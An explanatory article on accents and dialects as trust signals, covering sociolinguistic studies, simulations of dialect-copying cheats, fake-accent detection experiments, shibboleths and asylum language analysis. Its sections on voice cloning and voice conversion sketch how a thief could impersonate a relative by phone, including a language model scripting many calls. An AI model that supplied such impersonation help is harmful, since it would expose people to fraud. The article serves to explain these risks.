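# Dialect and in-group speech as trust signals when machines can imitate voices

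## Accents, dialects and synthetic voices

Within a sentence or two, most listeners have a guess about a speaker's age, where the speaker grew up, and whether the speaker comes from the listener's own community. Linguists and psychologists call that community the listener's in-group and everyone else the out-group. Listeners who think a speaker belongs to their in-group often also assume that the speaker will deal honestly with them. A feature of speech from which a listener infers that a speaker can be relied on is a trust signal. Such signals were useful partly because outsiders found them hard to copy, but software can now copy some of them easily.

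### Accent, dialect, in-group speech and code-switching

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation, including rhythm and intonation, typical of a person or group. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own words and grammar as well as its own accent. The Open University's free online course *English in the world today* gives New York speech as an example of an accent and Geordie, from Newcastle and the surrounding Tyneside region, as an example of a dialect. The University of Sheffield's *Dialectology* page cites "bread-cake", a Yorkshire word for what others would call a "roll". It is still a dialect word when a newsreader says it or someone writes it down, whereas an accent exists only in sound.

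Everyone has an accent and speaks a dialect. Linguists count standard British English as a dialect too, since listeners can also infer something about the speaker's social origin from it. The line between a dialect and a language is less clear. According to *Dialect vs. accent (vs. language)* (2018), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, speakers of two dialects should be able to understand each other. Swedish and Danish meet that condition but count as separate languages because each belongs to its own state.

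Listeners do not know all accents equally well. When Chris Montgomery tested British listeners in 2006, they most often recognised varieties from Liverpool, Newcastle, Birmingham, London and Manchester, all large, famous cities. A small-town accent may mean a great deal to local people but nothing to listeners forty miles away.

In-group speech is any way of talking by which members of a community recognise one another, and the community can be much smaller than a city. Eckert (2012), in *Three Waves of Variation Study*, describes her fieldwork in high schools in the Detroit suburbs, where students divided into "jocks", who built their social lives around school activities, and "burnouts", who built theirs around the neighbourhood and the wider urban area. Burnouts used more double negatives, such as "I didn't do nothing", and were ahead in three pronunciation changes that were spreading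 outward from the city. These pronunciations went with the group a teenager had joined, whatever their parents' social class. One small circle of burnout girls, who prided themselves on being the wildest, used these forms more than anyone else in the school and called the other burnouts jocks. People can therefore take up in-group speech after childhood, and use it more strongly as they commit themselves to a group.

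Code-switching is moving between languages or dialects within one conversation or sentence. The title of an article by the linguist Shana Poplack gives an example, "Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish y termino en español" (and I finish in Spanish). In *Themes in the study of code-switching*, Bullock and Toribio argue that such mixing shows mastery of both languages, though many people take it as a sign that the speaker has mastered neither. Their evidence is that bilinguals reject most of the possible mixtures. No Spanish–English bilingual, for example, would say or accept a version of Poplack's sentence that changed language at every other word. Switching in the middle of a sentence takes a good command of both grammars, although dropping a stock phrase such as "ya know" into a French sentence takes very little. Speakers of a single language do something similar when they shift between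 dialects or levels of formality.

### How a sound gets its social meaning

Listeners hear some speech sounds as honest, educated or local, though nothing in the sounds themselves carries those meanings. Linguists call this link between a way of speaking and a social identity indexicality. *The Sound of Silencing* (Ross, Markl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a two-way process in which a speaker uses a form that may express identification with a group, and a listener notices the form and uses it to place the speaker socially.

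The consonant r shows how much the meaning of an accent depends on who is listening. In November 1962, for *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*, Labov (1972) asked staff in three Manhattan shops for a department he knew was on the fourth floor. When they answered "Fourth floor", he said "Excuse me?" so that they would repeat it more carefully, then noted, out of sight, whether they had pronounced the r's. In 264 exchanges over about six and a half hours, staff at more prestigious shops pronounced the r more often. At expensive Saks 62% pronounced some or all of the r's, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at the discount store Klein's. Even at Klein's, use of the r rose from 5% to 18% in the careful repetition. People who seldom used the prestigious form apparently still knew it was prestigious.

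In England the same r has the opposite association. The standard accent of the south-east drops it in words like *car* and *fourth*, and to most English ears, people who keep it sound as if they come from the West Country, a region that television comedy has long made fun of. For *The trajectory of changing rhoticity in Bristol English*, Blaxter, Beeching and colleagues recorded 30 speakers in the region's largest city and found the r in slow decline. Individuals varied enormously, and among the younger women, some never pronounced it and one did so about 85% of the time. A speaker without the r may therefore still be from Bristol, which limits its use as a test of origin.

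Neighbours can disagree about which pronunciation sounds local. D'Onofrio and Senko (2026), in *Demarcating place authenticity in the CHICAGO vowel*, interviewed 56 lifelong Chicagoans from two adjoining areas that share a public high school. Some residents pronounce the stressed vowel of the city's name like the vowel in *lot*, others closer to the one in *thought*. The *thought*-like vowel was most typical of older white men, while Black women tended towards *lot*. Residents on both sides were attached to the place and had firm views about how a real Chicagoan says its name, but they disagreed about which vowel was authentic, so an impostor using either one could sound local to some residents and not to others. The sample included no Black men, so the full pattern may be more complicated.

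Children learn early to associate accents with personal qualities. Jeffries, Lawyer and colleagues (2025) measured the brain activity and responses of 27 five-year-olds in Essex and found that they already linked the prestigious southern English accent with being clever. These associations also change within a community. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, the local pronunciation of the vowel in words like *ride* was fading until some islanders revived it in the early 1960s. Eckert writes that the fishing families led the revival as tourism threatened their hold on the local economy. The pronunciation, which had once marked anybody from the island, became a way of claiming to be a true islander.

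Listeners apply the same habits to synthetic voices. Ross and colleagues used a commercial product from ElevenLabs to generate 30 voices from prompts such as "a voice that sounds polite", with no mention of age, sex or origin. They cut the recordings to about one second each and asked 60 North American listeners to describe the speaker. The listeners readily assigned an age, a gender, a race and an accent, and typed their own answer instead of choosing one of those offered in only 9 of 600 cases. They mostly heard all three "polite" voices and all three "educated" voices as British. Earlier experiments that Ross and colleagues review found that accent prejudice persists even when listeners know the voice is not human.

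### Three questions about one voice

A listener reacting to a voice may be judging whether the speaker is who they claim to be, whether the speaker belongs to the listener's group, or whether the speaker is human. In ordinary life people mostly make these judgments together, which is probably why they seldom notice that they are separate.

Suppose a woman in Newcastle answers the phone and hears her nephew say he has lost his wallet and needs money for a train. The caller is a thief from another country, using software that imitates a person's voice from a recording. The voice has her nephew's pitch and slight huskiness, but the vowels are a little off, closer to a newsreader's than to a Tyneside speaker's. It sounds like her nephew but not like someone from home. She may blame the line for the difference, and she never thinks to ask whether the voice is human.

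Suppose the caller is a con man from Gateshead, across the river, using his own voice. He is human and his local accent is genuine, but the aunt would not believe he was her nephew, because she knows what her nephew sounds like. He would do better to claim to be a police officer from the local station, because she has no remembered voice to compare with his and would have to judge him by his accent alone. A real nephew who had lost the ability to speak, and typed his messages into a device that spoke in his old voice, would fail any test for a human voice even though he was who he said he was.

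*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) summarises an experiment in which listeners heard a commercial system's imitations of real people's voices. They judged the imitation and the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Being able to recognise a familiar voice is therefore of little help in telling whether a person is producing it.

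Children also appear to judge whether a speaker belongs to their group separately from whether the speaker is nice. Kinzler and DeJesus (2013), in *Children's sociolinguistic evaluations of nice foreigners and mean Americans*, played five- and six-year-olds in Chicago pairs of voices, one with an American accent and one with a French accent. When the sentences were neutral, the children chose the American-accented speaker as a friend 82% of the time. When that speaker described doing something mean, such as pushing someone over in the playground, and the French-accented speaker described a kindness, the figure fell to 26%. When asked who was American, the children still chose the American accent 64% of the time. That result, from only 20 children, fell just short of statistical significance, but the same tendency appeared in all three experiments. Adults on the telephone usually have no record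 of the speaker's conduct to weigh against the accent.

### Text-to-speech, voice cloning and voice conversion

Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio. In the usual design, as Sun and colleagues describe it, one component converts the letters into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. An acoustic model then predicts what those sounds should be like from moment to moment, and a vocoder turns the prediction into a sound wave. The oldest systems joined recorded fragments, and listeners could hear the joins. Statistical systems of the 1990s and 2000s sounded smoother but flat. Neural networks made synthetic speech more convincing from 2016, when Google's WaveNet generated sound waves directly. The accent of a synthetic voice depends heavily on the recordings the system learned from, so a system trained on Californian speakers can pronounce the Yorkshire word "bread-cake"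 in a Californian accent.

Voice cloning is text-to-speech that imitates a particular person's voice from a recording, often a few seconds long. The user also supplies the text, which the person need never have spoken. A network called the speaker encoder converts the recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the acoustic model uses that list as it processes the text. Developers once had to build a speech database for each new voice, and later to retrain a model on the person's recordings, but many current systems need neither step. Cloning does not always reproduce the speaker's accent, and strong accents often require more recordings or additional training.

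Voice conversion software changes the voice in a real recording but keeps most of how the words were spoken. Somebody says the sentence aloud, and the system extracts the content and pitch of that performance, combines them with a numerical description of the target person's voice, and generates the sentence again. This mainly changes the timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart when they say the same word at the same pitch. The performer's own accent largely remains. Sun and colleagues report that these systems typically transfer timbre and average intonation but do not reliably reproduce the target's accent.

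Voice cloning starts from text and voice conversion starts from a person speaking, so an accent is evidence of different things in each case. Suppose a thief imitates a man's voice to deceive his aunt in Newcastle. If the thief uses cloning, he types the words, and the software produces the vowels based on a short recording of the nephew. If he is from nearby Gateshead and uses conversion, he talks into a microphone, and she hears her nephew's timbre with real Tyneside vowels, pauses and local turns of phrase. She can correctly recognise where the speaker comes from and still be wrong about who he is. Whether she is hearing a human being also has no clear answer, since a machine generates the sound while a person decides, second by second, what to say and how to say it.

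Voice conversion also takes more labor than voice cloning. Once a thief has a cloned voice, a script or a language model can supply the words for any number of calls. Conversion needs a performer for each conversation, and the performer must have the right accent only as long as software cannot change accents well. Researchers treat accent conversion as a separate, difficult problem, and the newer systems that attempt it still drift in intonation and perform poorly when a speaker switches languages.

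## Why an accent is hard to fake and how often listeners notice

A con man from Gateshead who telephones an aunt in Newcastle picked up his accent effortlessly as a small child, along with the rest of the language. A thief from another country would need months or years of practice to learn the same vowels and might never get them quite right. Because an accent is so much harder for outsiders to acquire, it is evidence of where a speaker grew up.

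Biologists call a signal honest when it is hard to fake. Suppose listeners do favours worth B to anyone who sounds local, and that sounding local takes effort c for a native and C for an outsider, measured on the same scale as B. If c is less than B, and B is less than C, natives gain by using the accent and outsiders lose by learning it. Everybody has to speak with some accent, so c is close to zero for a native, and whether the accent is honest depends on whether C is greater than B. It surely is for a thief who hopes for one train fare, but perhaps not for a spy who plans to live in the town for ten years. "Honest" describes the accent and not the person, so a local con man's accent is honest too.

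Cohen (2012), in *The Evolution of Tag-Based Cooperation in Humans*, argues that an accent is harder to fake than most other markers of group membership. Anyone can copy a badge or a hairstyle in an afternoon. Linguists still dispute whether an adult can ever acquire a fully native pronunciation, but Cohen thinks the dispute matters little here. Even if some adults can, they need long immersion among native speakers, and a swindler who plans to move on soon does not have time for that.

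### What newcomers to Philadelphia could not learn

Philadelphia's short-a, the vowel in words like *bad* and *sad*, is a well-studied example of a pattern that outsiders rarely master. Traditional Philadelphia speech has two versions of it, a lax one close to the ordinary vowel of *cat* and a tense one made higher and further forward in the mouth. The choice depends partly on the next consonant and partly on the individual word. *Bad*, *mad* and *glad* take the tense vowel while *sad* and *dad* take the lax one, and nothing in the sounds of the words explains why. *What is to be learned* (Labov, 2012) reports that 112 native adults from every social class used these five words a total of 259 times in everyday speech and departed from the pattern only once, with a lax *glad*.

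In the 1970s Arvilla Payne studied children in King of Prussia, a new town outside Philadelphia. Half its residents came from the Philadelphia area and half from places with very different vowels, such as Massachusetts, New York and Cleveland. According to Labov, the out-of-state children learned the simpler local features well. In these features, a vowel changes in the same way in every word. For each of five such vowels, 40% to 68% of the children had fully acquired the local pronunciation, and most of the others had partly acquired it. Most children who arrived by age four adapted well to all five. The three oldest arrivals acquired only one, the vowel in words like *go*. Friends also mattered. The more often other people mentioned a child in their interviews, the more Philadelphia features that child had.

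Short-a was much harder. Even children born in Philadelphia did not acquire the full pattern unless their parents spoke the dialect. Sneller, Fruehwald and Yang (2016) offer an explanation based on how children learn rules. They compare the Philadelphia system with a simpler one, in which the vowel is tense only before nasal consonants such as *n* and *m*. In Yang's theory, a child accepts a rule covering N words if no more than N divided by the natural logarithm of N are exceptions, which allows 21 exceptions in 100 words. They built random vocabularies containing different shares of words from each system, 1,000 for each share, and checked whether a learner would settle on the nasal rule. Learners tended to do so once just over 40% of the words followed the nasal system. A child who hears that system from both parents could easily pass that point, even if the neighbours speak the Philadelphia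 dialect.

A person with a perfect short-a therefore probably had local parents as well as a local childhood, so the vowel is excellent evidence of membership. A mistake is poor evidence that someone is an outsider, because some people who have lived in the city all their lives also get the vowel wrong. Using it as a shibboleth, a test word or sound that outsiders tend to get wrong, would turn those people away.

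### Simulations of cheats who copy a dialect

Outsiders have a reason to fake an accent only if people treat those who sound local better. It is unclear how this habit could survive, because anyone who copies the accent can collect favours and return none. Nettle and Dunbar (1997) examined the problem in *Social Markers and the Evolution of Reciprocal Exchange* by simulating 100 creatures spread along a line, each more likely to meet near neighbours than distant ones. When two meet, either can give up 1 unit of wealth to provide the other with a gift worth 2. Both gain if they exchange gifts, but in any single meeting each does better by taking without giving. A creature remembers only its last five rounds, though it may meet as many as 40 others. At the end of each generation, some of the richest reproduce and an equal number of the poorest die.

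Cooperators in this simulation give to everyone except those they remember failing to give back. Five cheats, who never give, always take over from 95 cooperators, because there is always somebody who has not met them or has forgotten them. But the cheats die out if the creatures can remember 20 rounds or more. Cooperation therefore breaks down when a population becomes too large for its members to remember one another.

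Nettle and Dunbar then gave every creature a dialect, a string of six numbers that starts as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. A new type, the polyglot, gives only to creatures that match it on at least five of the six numbers. It adopts the dialect of anyone who gives it a gift, and at each exchange there is a 1% chance that one of its numbers changes at random. Polyglots that trade with each other keep their numbers aligned and drift away from those they don't trade with, so several dialects form within a generation. The cheats do very well at the start of each generation, when everyone still sounds alike, but they never update their numbers, so they later get nothing. The cheats cannot take over as long as a generation lasts at least 1,000 rounds.

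A mimic is a cheat that also copies the dialect of whoever gives it a gift. Five mimics take over a population of polyglots when the chance of a random dialect change is 1%, and that chance must be about 50% to keep them out for good. After taking a gift, a mimic cannot take another from the same victim until the victim forgets, five rounds later. If two of the victim's numbers have changed by then, the mimic no longer passes. If the victim makes five exchanges in the meantime, the chance that random changes alone have altered two different numbers is less than one in a thousand at the 1% rate and about three in four at the 50% rate.

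No human dialect changes nearly that fast. In one of the quicker changes Labov describes, Philadelphia adults in the mid-1970s used the tense vowel in *planet* 18% of the time, and by 1990 children aged three to five used it 93% of the time. An impostor who learned the accent from old recordings might get *planet* wrong, but one who had listened to Philadelphians recently would not. Human listeners have a different protection, which is that no adult can copy a whole dialect perfectly and without effort after one meeting, as the simulated mimic does. Software that could reproduce a person's accent from a few seconds of audio would be much closer to Nettle and Dunbar's mimic than any human impostor is.

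Nettle and Dunbar call their simulation "entirely notional", and other simulations have contradicted the idea that markers of this kind help to create linguistic diversity. There is some evidence from real people, however. In *An experimental study of social selection and frequency of interaction*, Roberts had volunteers play an anonymous economic game by instant message in an invented "alien" language. Players who interacted with their team-mates often enough could recognise them by how they wrote.

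*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulates cooperation without memory or geography. Each of its 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. Agent A helps agent B if their tags differ by no more than A's tolerance. Helping lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 1. In each generation every agent gets three chances to help another agent chosen at random, and agents with higher scores leave more offspring, whose tags and tolerances occasionally mutate. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped 73.6% of the time. With only two chances per generation, they helped 4.3% of the time. Agents need to meet often enough for a cluster with similar tags to form and prosper.

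These clusters do not last. One grows to 75–80% of the population, and its members' tolerance slowly drifts upwards. Eventually a mutant appears with a tag close enough to receive help from nearly everyone and a tolerance so narrow that it helps almost nobody. Its descendants crowd out the old cluster. Since they share a tag, they help one another, and the cycle begins again.

Two biologists pointed out a weakness in this result in 2002. Tolerance in the model cannot fall below zero, so agents with identical tags always help each other, which excludes the most obvious cheat, an agent that has the right tag but never helps. When the biologists reran the simulation and let tolerance fall slightly below zero, the rate of helping dropped to about 1.5%. The original modellers replied that this version produced far too many mutants that never help. With fewer of them, they said, cooperation returned,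 to an extent that depended on how much helpers gave up and how often agents met. They also suggested that tags that are hard to copy, such as accents, might slow the spread of cheats.

That last point helps against impostors but not against the con man from Gateshead, who has the right tag by birth. Later models deal with cheats like him by reintroducing geography. In one that Cohen describes, by Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, agents interact with their neighbours and offspring stay close to their parents. Cheats end up living among other cheats, while agents who help only those with their own tag live among helpers and come to make up 77% of the population. The telephone removes that protection because a caller need not live near the people he cheats.

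Some anthropologists, in a competing account that Cohen discusses, think people use accents mainly to find others who share their customs, whether or not those others are generous. Suppose two traders each gain 1 from a deal, and a little more if they agree on what a handshake commits them to. A trader who fakes the accent of a group whose customs he does not know will attract partners with whom his deals go worse, so he gains nothing by faking.

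Accents can come to predict customs almost by accident. Suppose 90% of people in one valley have a certain accent and 90% follow a certain custom, with no connection between the two, while in a second valley both figures are 10%. Within either valley, accent doesn't predict custom. But if the two populations mix in equal numbers, 82% of people have either both the accent and the custom or neither, so accent becomes a good guide. People who deal with those who sound like them now do better, others imitate them, and the connection gets stronger.

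This account explains why people might prefer a familiar accent even if it were easy to copy, but it applies only when both sides want the deal to succeed. A thief who asks a woman for money while posing as her nephew has no use for shared customs, so the accent protects her only to the extent that it is hard to imitate.

### How often listeners catch a fake

An accent that is hard to imitate protects people only if they notice imitations. Cohen reviews earlier experiments that found imitators can fool listeners, although the researchers often chose speakers with unusually good pronunciation. Native speakers of the accent still readily noticed the speakers' slips, but listeners who were only familiar with the accent did not.

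In *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (2024), Goodman, Crema and colleagues tested amateurs on seven accents: north-east England, Belfast, Dublin, Bristol, Glasgow, Essex and received pronunciation (RP), the standard accent of British English. Native speakers of each accent first recorded sentences that the researchers had written to bring out the differences between accents, such as "Jenny told him to face up to his weight". Volunteers then imitated recordings of the accents they did not speak, trying each sentence twice, and the researchers picked the six best imitations for each accent. More than a month later, 55 volunteers heard recordings in their own accent, half of them genuine and half fake, each about two seconds long, and judged whether each speaker was faking. They were right in 424 of 618 answers, or 69%.

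The second phase was online and open to anyone from the United Kingdom or Ireland. People who spoke one of the seven accents took the same test as before, on their own accent. Everyone else heard 14 recordings, one genuine and one fake for each accent. The analysis included 934 people, who gave 11,672 answers and got 61.6% of them right. Over both phases, listeners were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

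Native speakers did modestly better than other listeners. Goodman and colleagues estimate that speakers of the seven accents were right between 62% and 73% of the time, and other listeners between 56% and 65%. (Their statistical model gives a 95% probability that the true rate lies within each interval.) Differences between regions were larger. According to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers led the study, accuracy was roughly 65–85% among listeners from Glasgow, Belfast, Dublin and the north-east, with Belfast the best. For Essex, Bristol and London (which stood in for RP), the intervals ran from just above 50% to between 65% and 75%. Every native group beat chance, but natives were clearly better than outsiders at judging the same accent only for Dublin, Glasgow and north-east England.

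After newspapers covered the study, the researchers repeated it through newspaper websites and opened it to people anywhere in the world. In this follow-up, also titled *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, Goodman and Foley (2025) analysed 28,100 answers from 2,033 people. Most of those with a known location were in the United States. Listeners who spoke none of the seven accents did only slightly better than chance. Native speakers again did better, with large differences among them.

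| Listener's own accent | Listeners | Correct answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 34 | 71–81% |
| Dublin | 42 | 71–80% |
| Belfast | 28 | 62–75% |
| Bristol | 4 | 52–78% |
| Essex | 8 | 46–69% |
| RP | 60 | 50–60% |
| North-east England | 5 | 40–66% |
| None of the seven | 1,852 | 50–57% |

The results for Glasgow, Dublin and Belfast held up well. RP speakers were no better at spotting a fake RP accent than outsiders were at the test as a whole. The follow-up had four listeners from Bristol, eight from Essex and five from the north-east, too few to confirm or overturn the earlier results for those places.

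### Why Glasgow might do better than Essex

Goodman and colleagues attribute the regional differences to history. People in Belfast, Glasgow, Dublin and the north-east have had centuries of tension with outsiders, particularly with south-east England. The researchers suggest that such conflict leads people to treat their accent as a sign of who belongs and to listen closely for impostors. Many speakers of the Essex accent, by contrast, moved to Essex from London within the past 25 years and have had less reason to distinguish insiders from outsiders. According to the university, Goodman also links the detection of fake accents to cultural homogeneity, meaning how similar people's values are within an area.

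The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers measured neither conflict nor cohesion, and with only seven accents, almost any difference between Glasgow and Belfast and Essex and London would fit the results equally well. Their closest test of homogeneity was whether a region's ethnic diversity predicted how well its people did, and the result was inconclusive.

Another possible explanation is exposure. People in London and Essex hear many accents every day, which the researchers suggest could make them less attuned to a fake. Other research that Cohen cites seems to point the opposite way, since people who have lived in several regions are better at telling where a speaker comes from than people who have never moved. The two findings may be compatible, because placing a stranger's accent takes broad experience, while catching a fake version of one's own takes a narrow and exact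 idea of how a neighbour can sound. Someone who has heard many London accents may reasonably hesitate to call an unfamiliar one fake.

Variation within a place would also make fakes harder to detect. Bristolians differ so much in whether they pronounce the r in words like *car* that they can infer very little about a speaker from a missing r. Glasgow speakers may vary less. RP is a special case because it is the accent of a social class and a style of broadcasting as much as of a place. Nearly everyone in Britain has heard hours of it, which helps imitators and gives native speakers no special advantage as listeners.

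Some accents may also be harder to fake, or the six fakes chosen for some accents may have been worse. Goodman and Foley reject the idea that the Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow accents are unusually hard to fake, because RP speakers did no better than the largely American group of outsiders. But the RP speakers heard only RP, so their low scores could also mean that RP is unusually easy to fake. Natives of Dublin and Glasgow beat outsiders who judged the same accents, which is stronger evidence of listener skill, although the imitators may have made mistakes that only a native would notice. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many more fakes of each accent and a record of how many accents each listener hears at home and at work.

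### What two seconds of reading leave out

We can't tell from an accuracy of 62% how many impostors would get through, because the researchers counted accepting a fake and rejecting a genuine speaker as the same kind of error. Suppose one listener accepts 62% of genuine speakers and catches 62% of fakes, while another accepts 90% of genuine speakers and catches only 34% of fakes. If half the speakers are fakes, both listeners are right 62% of the time, but the first lets through 38% of the impostors and the second lets through 66%. Psychologists therefore measure sensitivity, how well a listener tells the two apart, separately from bias, how far the listener leans towards one answer.

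Bias probably matters more outside the experiment. The volunteers knew that some speakers were faking, since the researchers asked about each one, and half of them were. People answering the phone get no such warning. If they usually assume a local accent is real, they may never use whatever skill they have at spotting fakes.

The imitators also differed from real impostors. They had two tries at each sentence and nothing to gain by fooling anyone, whereas a fraudster could practise for weeks. But they were reading a script straight after hearing a native speaker say it, which is about the easiest kind of imitation. A fraudster in conversation has to keep the accent going while thinking of what to say, and has to get the dialect's words and grammar right without a script.

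Reading aloud can also mislead listeners about honest speakers. Johnson and Nycz (2015) studied adults who had moved to a different dialect area, and children who spoke one dialect at home and another outside it. Both groups sounded more like their new community in spontaneous speech than when reading word lists. A reading test may therefore make people who settled in an area long ago sound more foreign than they do to their neighbours in conversation.

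A longer recording gives a listener more chances to hear a slip, and in conversation she can ask a question the caller has not prepared for. Goodman and colleagues expect that people would catch more fakes with longer recordings or face to face, and that listeners from Glasgow and Belfast would still do better than those from London.

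## Shibboleths and official language tests

In the experiments by Goodman and colleagues, listeners caught fakes partly because they had been told to listen for them. A shibboleth test makes a listener pay the same attention outside an experiment. The tester picks a word containing a sound that the tester's group makes and the suspect's group does not, then asks the suspect to say the word aloud. Someone who knows the sound listens and decides, often on the spot, what happens to the suspect.

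Unlike a password, a shibboleth can still work after it becomes public. A suspect may know the word and know that it is a test, and still fail, because adults rarely master a sound they did not grow up with. Many cannot hear the difference between that sound and their own version of it, so they don't notice that they have failed. The tester can still make mistakes, turning away a genuine member or letting in an outsider.

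### Grain, parsley and bread

The term *shibboleth* comes from a story in chapter 12 of the Book of Judges, in the Hebrew Bible. Men of Ephraim, a tribe west of the River Jordan, cross over to quarrel with Jephthah, the leader of Gilead on the eastern side, and lose the battle. The Gileadites then seize the fords and ask each fugitive who wants to cross whether he is an Ephraimite. If he says no, they tell him to say *shibboleth*, which means an ear of grain or a stream, and kill him if he says *sibboleth*. In the story, 42,000 Ephraimites die.

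The test depended on the first consonant of *shibboleth*, although scholars disagree about exactly how each side pronounced it. One proposal is that the Gileadites said something like an English *th*. Modern scholars date the Book of Judges to around the seventh century BCE, long after the events it describes, so the story is better evidence that people understood this kind of test than that the Gileadites used it. Nobody in the story is misidentified, but the test would have killed a traveller from another tribe who shared the Ephraimite *s* and let through an Ephraimite who had grown up in Gilead.

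Over about a week in October 1937, the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo had his army kill Haitians living in the north-west of the country. Estimates of the dead vary widely, and a commonly cited range is 17,000 to 35,000. In the best-known account, soldiers tested people by holding up a sprig of parsley and asking what it was. The Spanish word, *perejil*, has an *r* made with a tap of the tongue tip and a *j* like the *ch* in Scottish *loch*. Speakers of Haitian Creole make their *r* at the back of the mouth and have no such *j*, so they tended to get both wrong.

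Historians doubt that the word decided many deaths. Richard Turits, who collected testimony about the massacre with Lauren Derby, points out that many victims had lived on the Dominican side all their lives and spoke fluent Spanish. In the small bilingual communities of the border, neighbours and local officials already knew whose parents were Haitian. Someone who said *perejil* perfectly could therefore still be killed, and if soldiers did ask, the answer may only have confirmed a decision they had already made. Good Spanish often did not save Haitians, although in theory the test would have missed those who spoke it well and wrongly caught Dominicans who stumbled over the word out of fear.

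After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainians began asking suspected Russian infiltrators to say *palianytsia*, the name of a round wheat loaf. Russian speakers have the most trouble with the ending. The Ukrainian *ts* in this word is soft, made with the middle of the tongue raised as if to say *y*, whereas the Russian *ts* is always hard. Russians also tend to soften the *n* before it, which Ukrainians keep hard. Millions of Ukrainians grew up speaking mainly Russian, and the older ones, who may have had little schooling in Ukrainian, are the most likely to sound like infiltrators. The test also wouldn't catch a collaborator from a Ukrainian-speaking village.

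How the listener responds to a failure matters as much as the sound being tested. At the fords of the Jordan, one wrong consonant meant death. A Ukrainian soldier who hears a hard *ts* can ask more questions and request documents, so the same rate of false alarms does much less harm.

Tim McNamara, an applied linguist who specialised in language testing, treats such episodes as language tests. In *21st Century Shibboleth* (2005) he compares them with the tests that modern states use on migrants and asylum seekers, and argues that both are really tests of the speaker's identity. Unlike in an ordinary exam, knowing more can count against the speaker in a shibboleth, since a good command of the neighbouring country's dialect is grounds for suspicion. McNamara also borrows the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea that the same word protects one community at its border and marks other people for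 exclusion.

### Language analysis in asylum cases

Many asylum seekers have no passport, and their claim may depend on which side of a border they come from. Since the 1990s, several governments have therefore commissioned language analysis for the determination of origin. An interviewer records a conversation with the applicant. An analyst then examines the applicant's pronunciation, grammar, vocabulary and loanwords, and reports where the applicant probably comes from. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has ordered such reports since 1998, based on 30-minute interviews, according to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag.

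Half an hour of speech is much more useful than a single word, because an analyst can weigh one odd vowel against everything else the speaker says. But the analyst still has to know which features matter. McNamara, Diana Eades and colleagues examined 58 decisions by Australia's refugee tribunal in 2003 and found reports that relied on popular beliefs about language. Analysts had treated a few Urdu or Iranian words in the speech of Afghan Hazaras as signs that they were not from Afghanistan, although refugees who have spent years in Pakistan or Iran naturally pick up such words.

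In June 2004 a group of linguists from several countries published guidelines for governments. Their central point was that language can't show a person's nationality, which is a legal status. At best it shows the community in which the person learned to speak. They asked governments to use qualified linguists and not to substitute untrained native speakers. They also told linguists to express their certainty in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely", never in percentages, and said officials should always weigh a linguist's report together with other evidence.

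The linguists' caution about native speakers is open to dispute. In a 2011 study by Paul Foulkes and Kim Wilson, untrained Ghanaians were better than academic phoneticians at picking out Ghanaian speakers of English. This fits the finding that people are better at spotting fakes of their own accent. Some companies have a native speaker listen and a linguist check the reasoning, but a linguist who does not know the dialect is limited in what they can check.

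The UK Supreme Court considered reports by one of these companies, the Swedish firm Sprakab, in 2014. Two people known as MN and KY said they came from Somalia, but Sprakab's analysts, working from telephone interviews, placed their speech in Kenya. A tribunal in an earlier case had advised judges to give Sprakab's reports considerable weight. Lord Carnwath, writing for a unanimous court, rejected that advice. Judges may admit such reports, even from anonymous analysts, but must examine each analyst's expertise and reasoning. The court also objected to analysts who went beyond language and commented on how much the applicants knew about their supposed home, and it dismissed the Home Secretary's appeal.

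In 2016, McNamara, Carolien van den Hazelkamp and Maaike Verrips argued that language analysis should meet the same standards as any other high-stakes language test. Its users would need to state exactly what it measures and show that it does so, which would include reporting error rates. The most revealing recent figures come from Germany, which now uses software for part of the analysis.

### Germany's dialect software

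BAMF introduced its dialect identification assistant, DIAS, in 2017. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links the decision to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. He gave his asylum interview in French, so two minutes of speaking Arabic would probably have exposed him. Staff had used the software almost 10,000 times by April 2018, according to a Bundestag paper.

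Under BAMF's *Dienstanweisung für das AVS Sprachbiometrie*, an internal instruction, staff may ask for a speech sample when an applicant has no valid papers or the papers look forged. Staff call an internal number and enter the applicant's file number. After a tone, the applicant speaks for at least two minutes with as few pauses as possible, describing a picture or talking about anything they like. Juliane Beck explains in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) that the software compares the sounds, the frequency of different phonemes and the sentence structure with statistical models of each dialect. The resulting report lists probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. It goes into the applicant's file, and the interviewer can use it to prepare questions about the applicant's origin.

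DIAS covers five broad groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) as well as Dari and Farsi. BAMF stopped using it for Pashto in April 2023. The figures in the table come from the federal government's November 2023 answer to opposition MPs, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung 2023), and from *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast 2026). The recognition rate is the share of test recordings that the software assigns to the right dialect.

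| Period | Uses | Reports that did not support the applicant's claim | Recognition rate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% | about 80% for Arabic, 73% for Dari, 77% for Pashto |
| First half of 2023 | 22,947 | 19% | about 87% for Arabic |
| First half of 2024 | 2,431 | 9% | 86% (a figure given in June 2024) |

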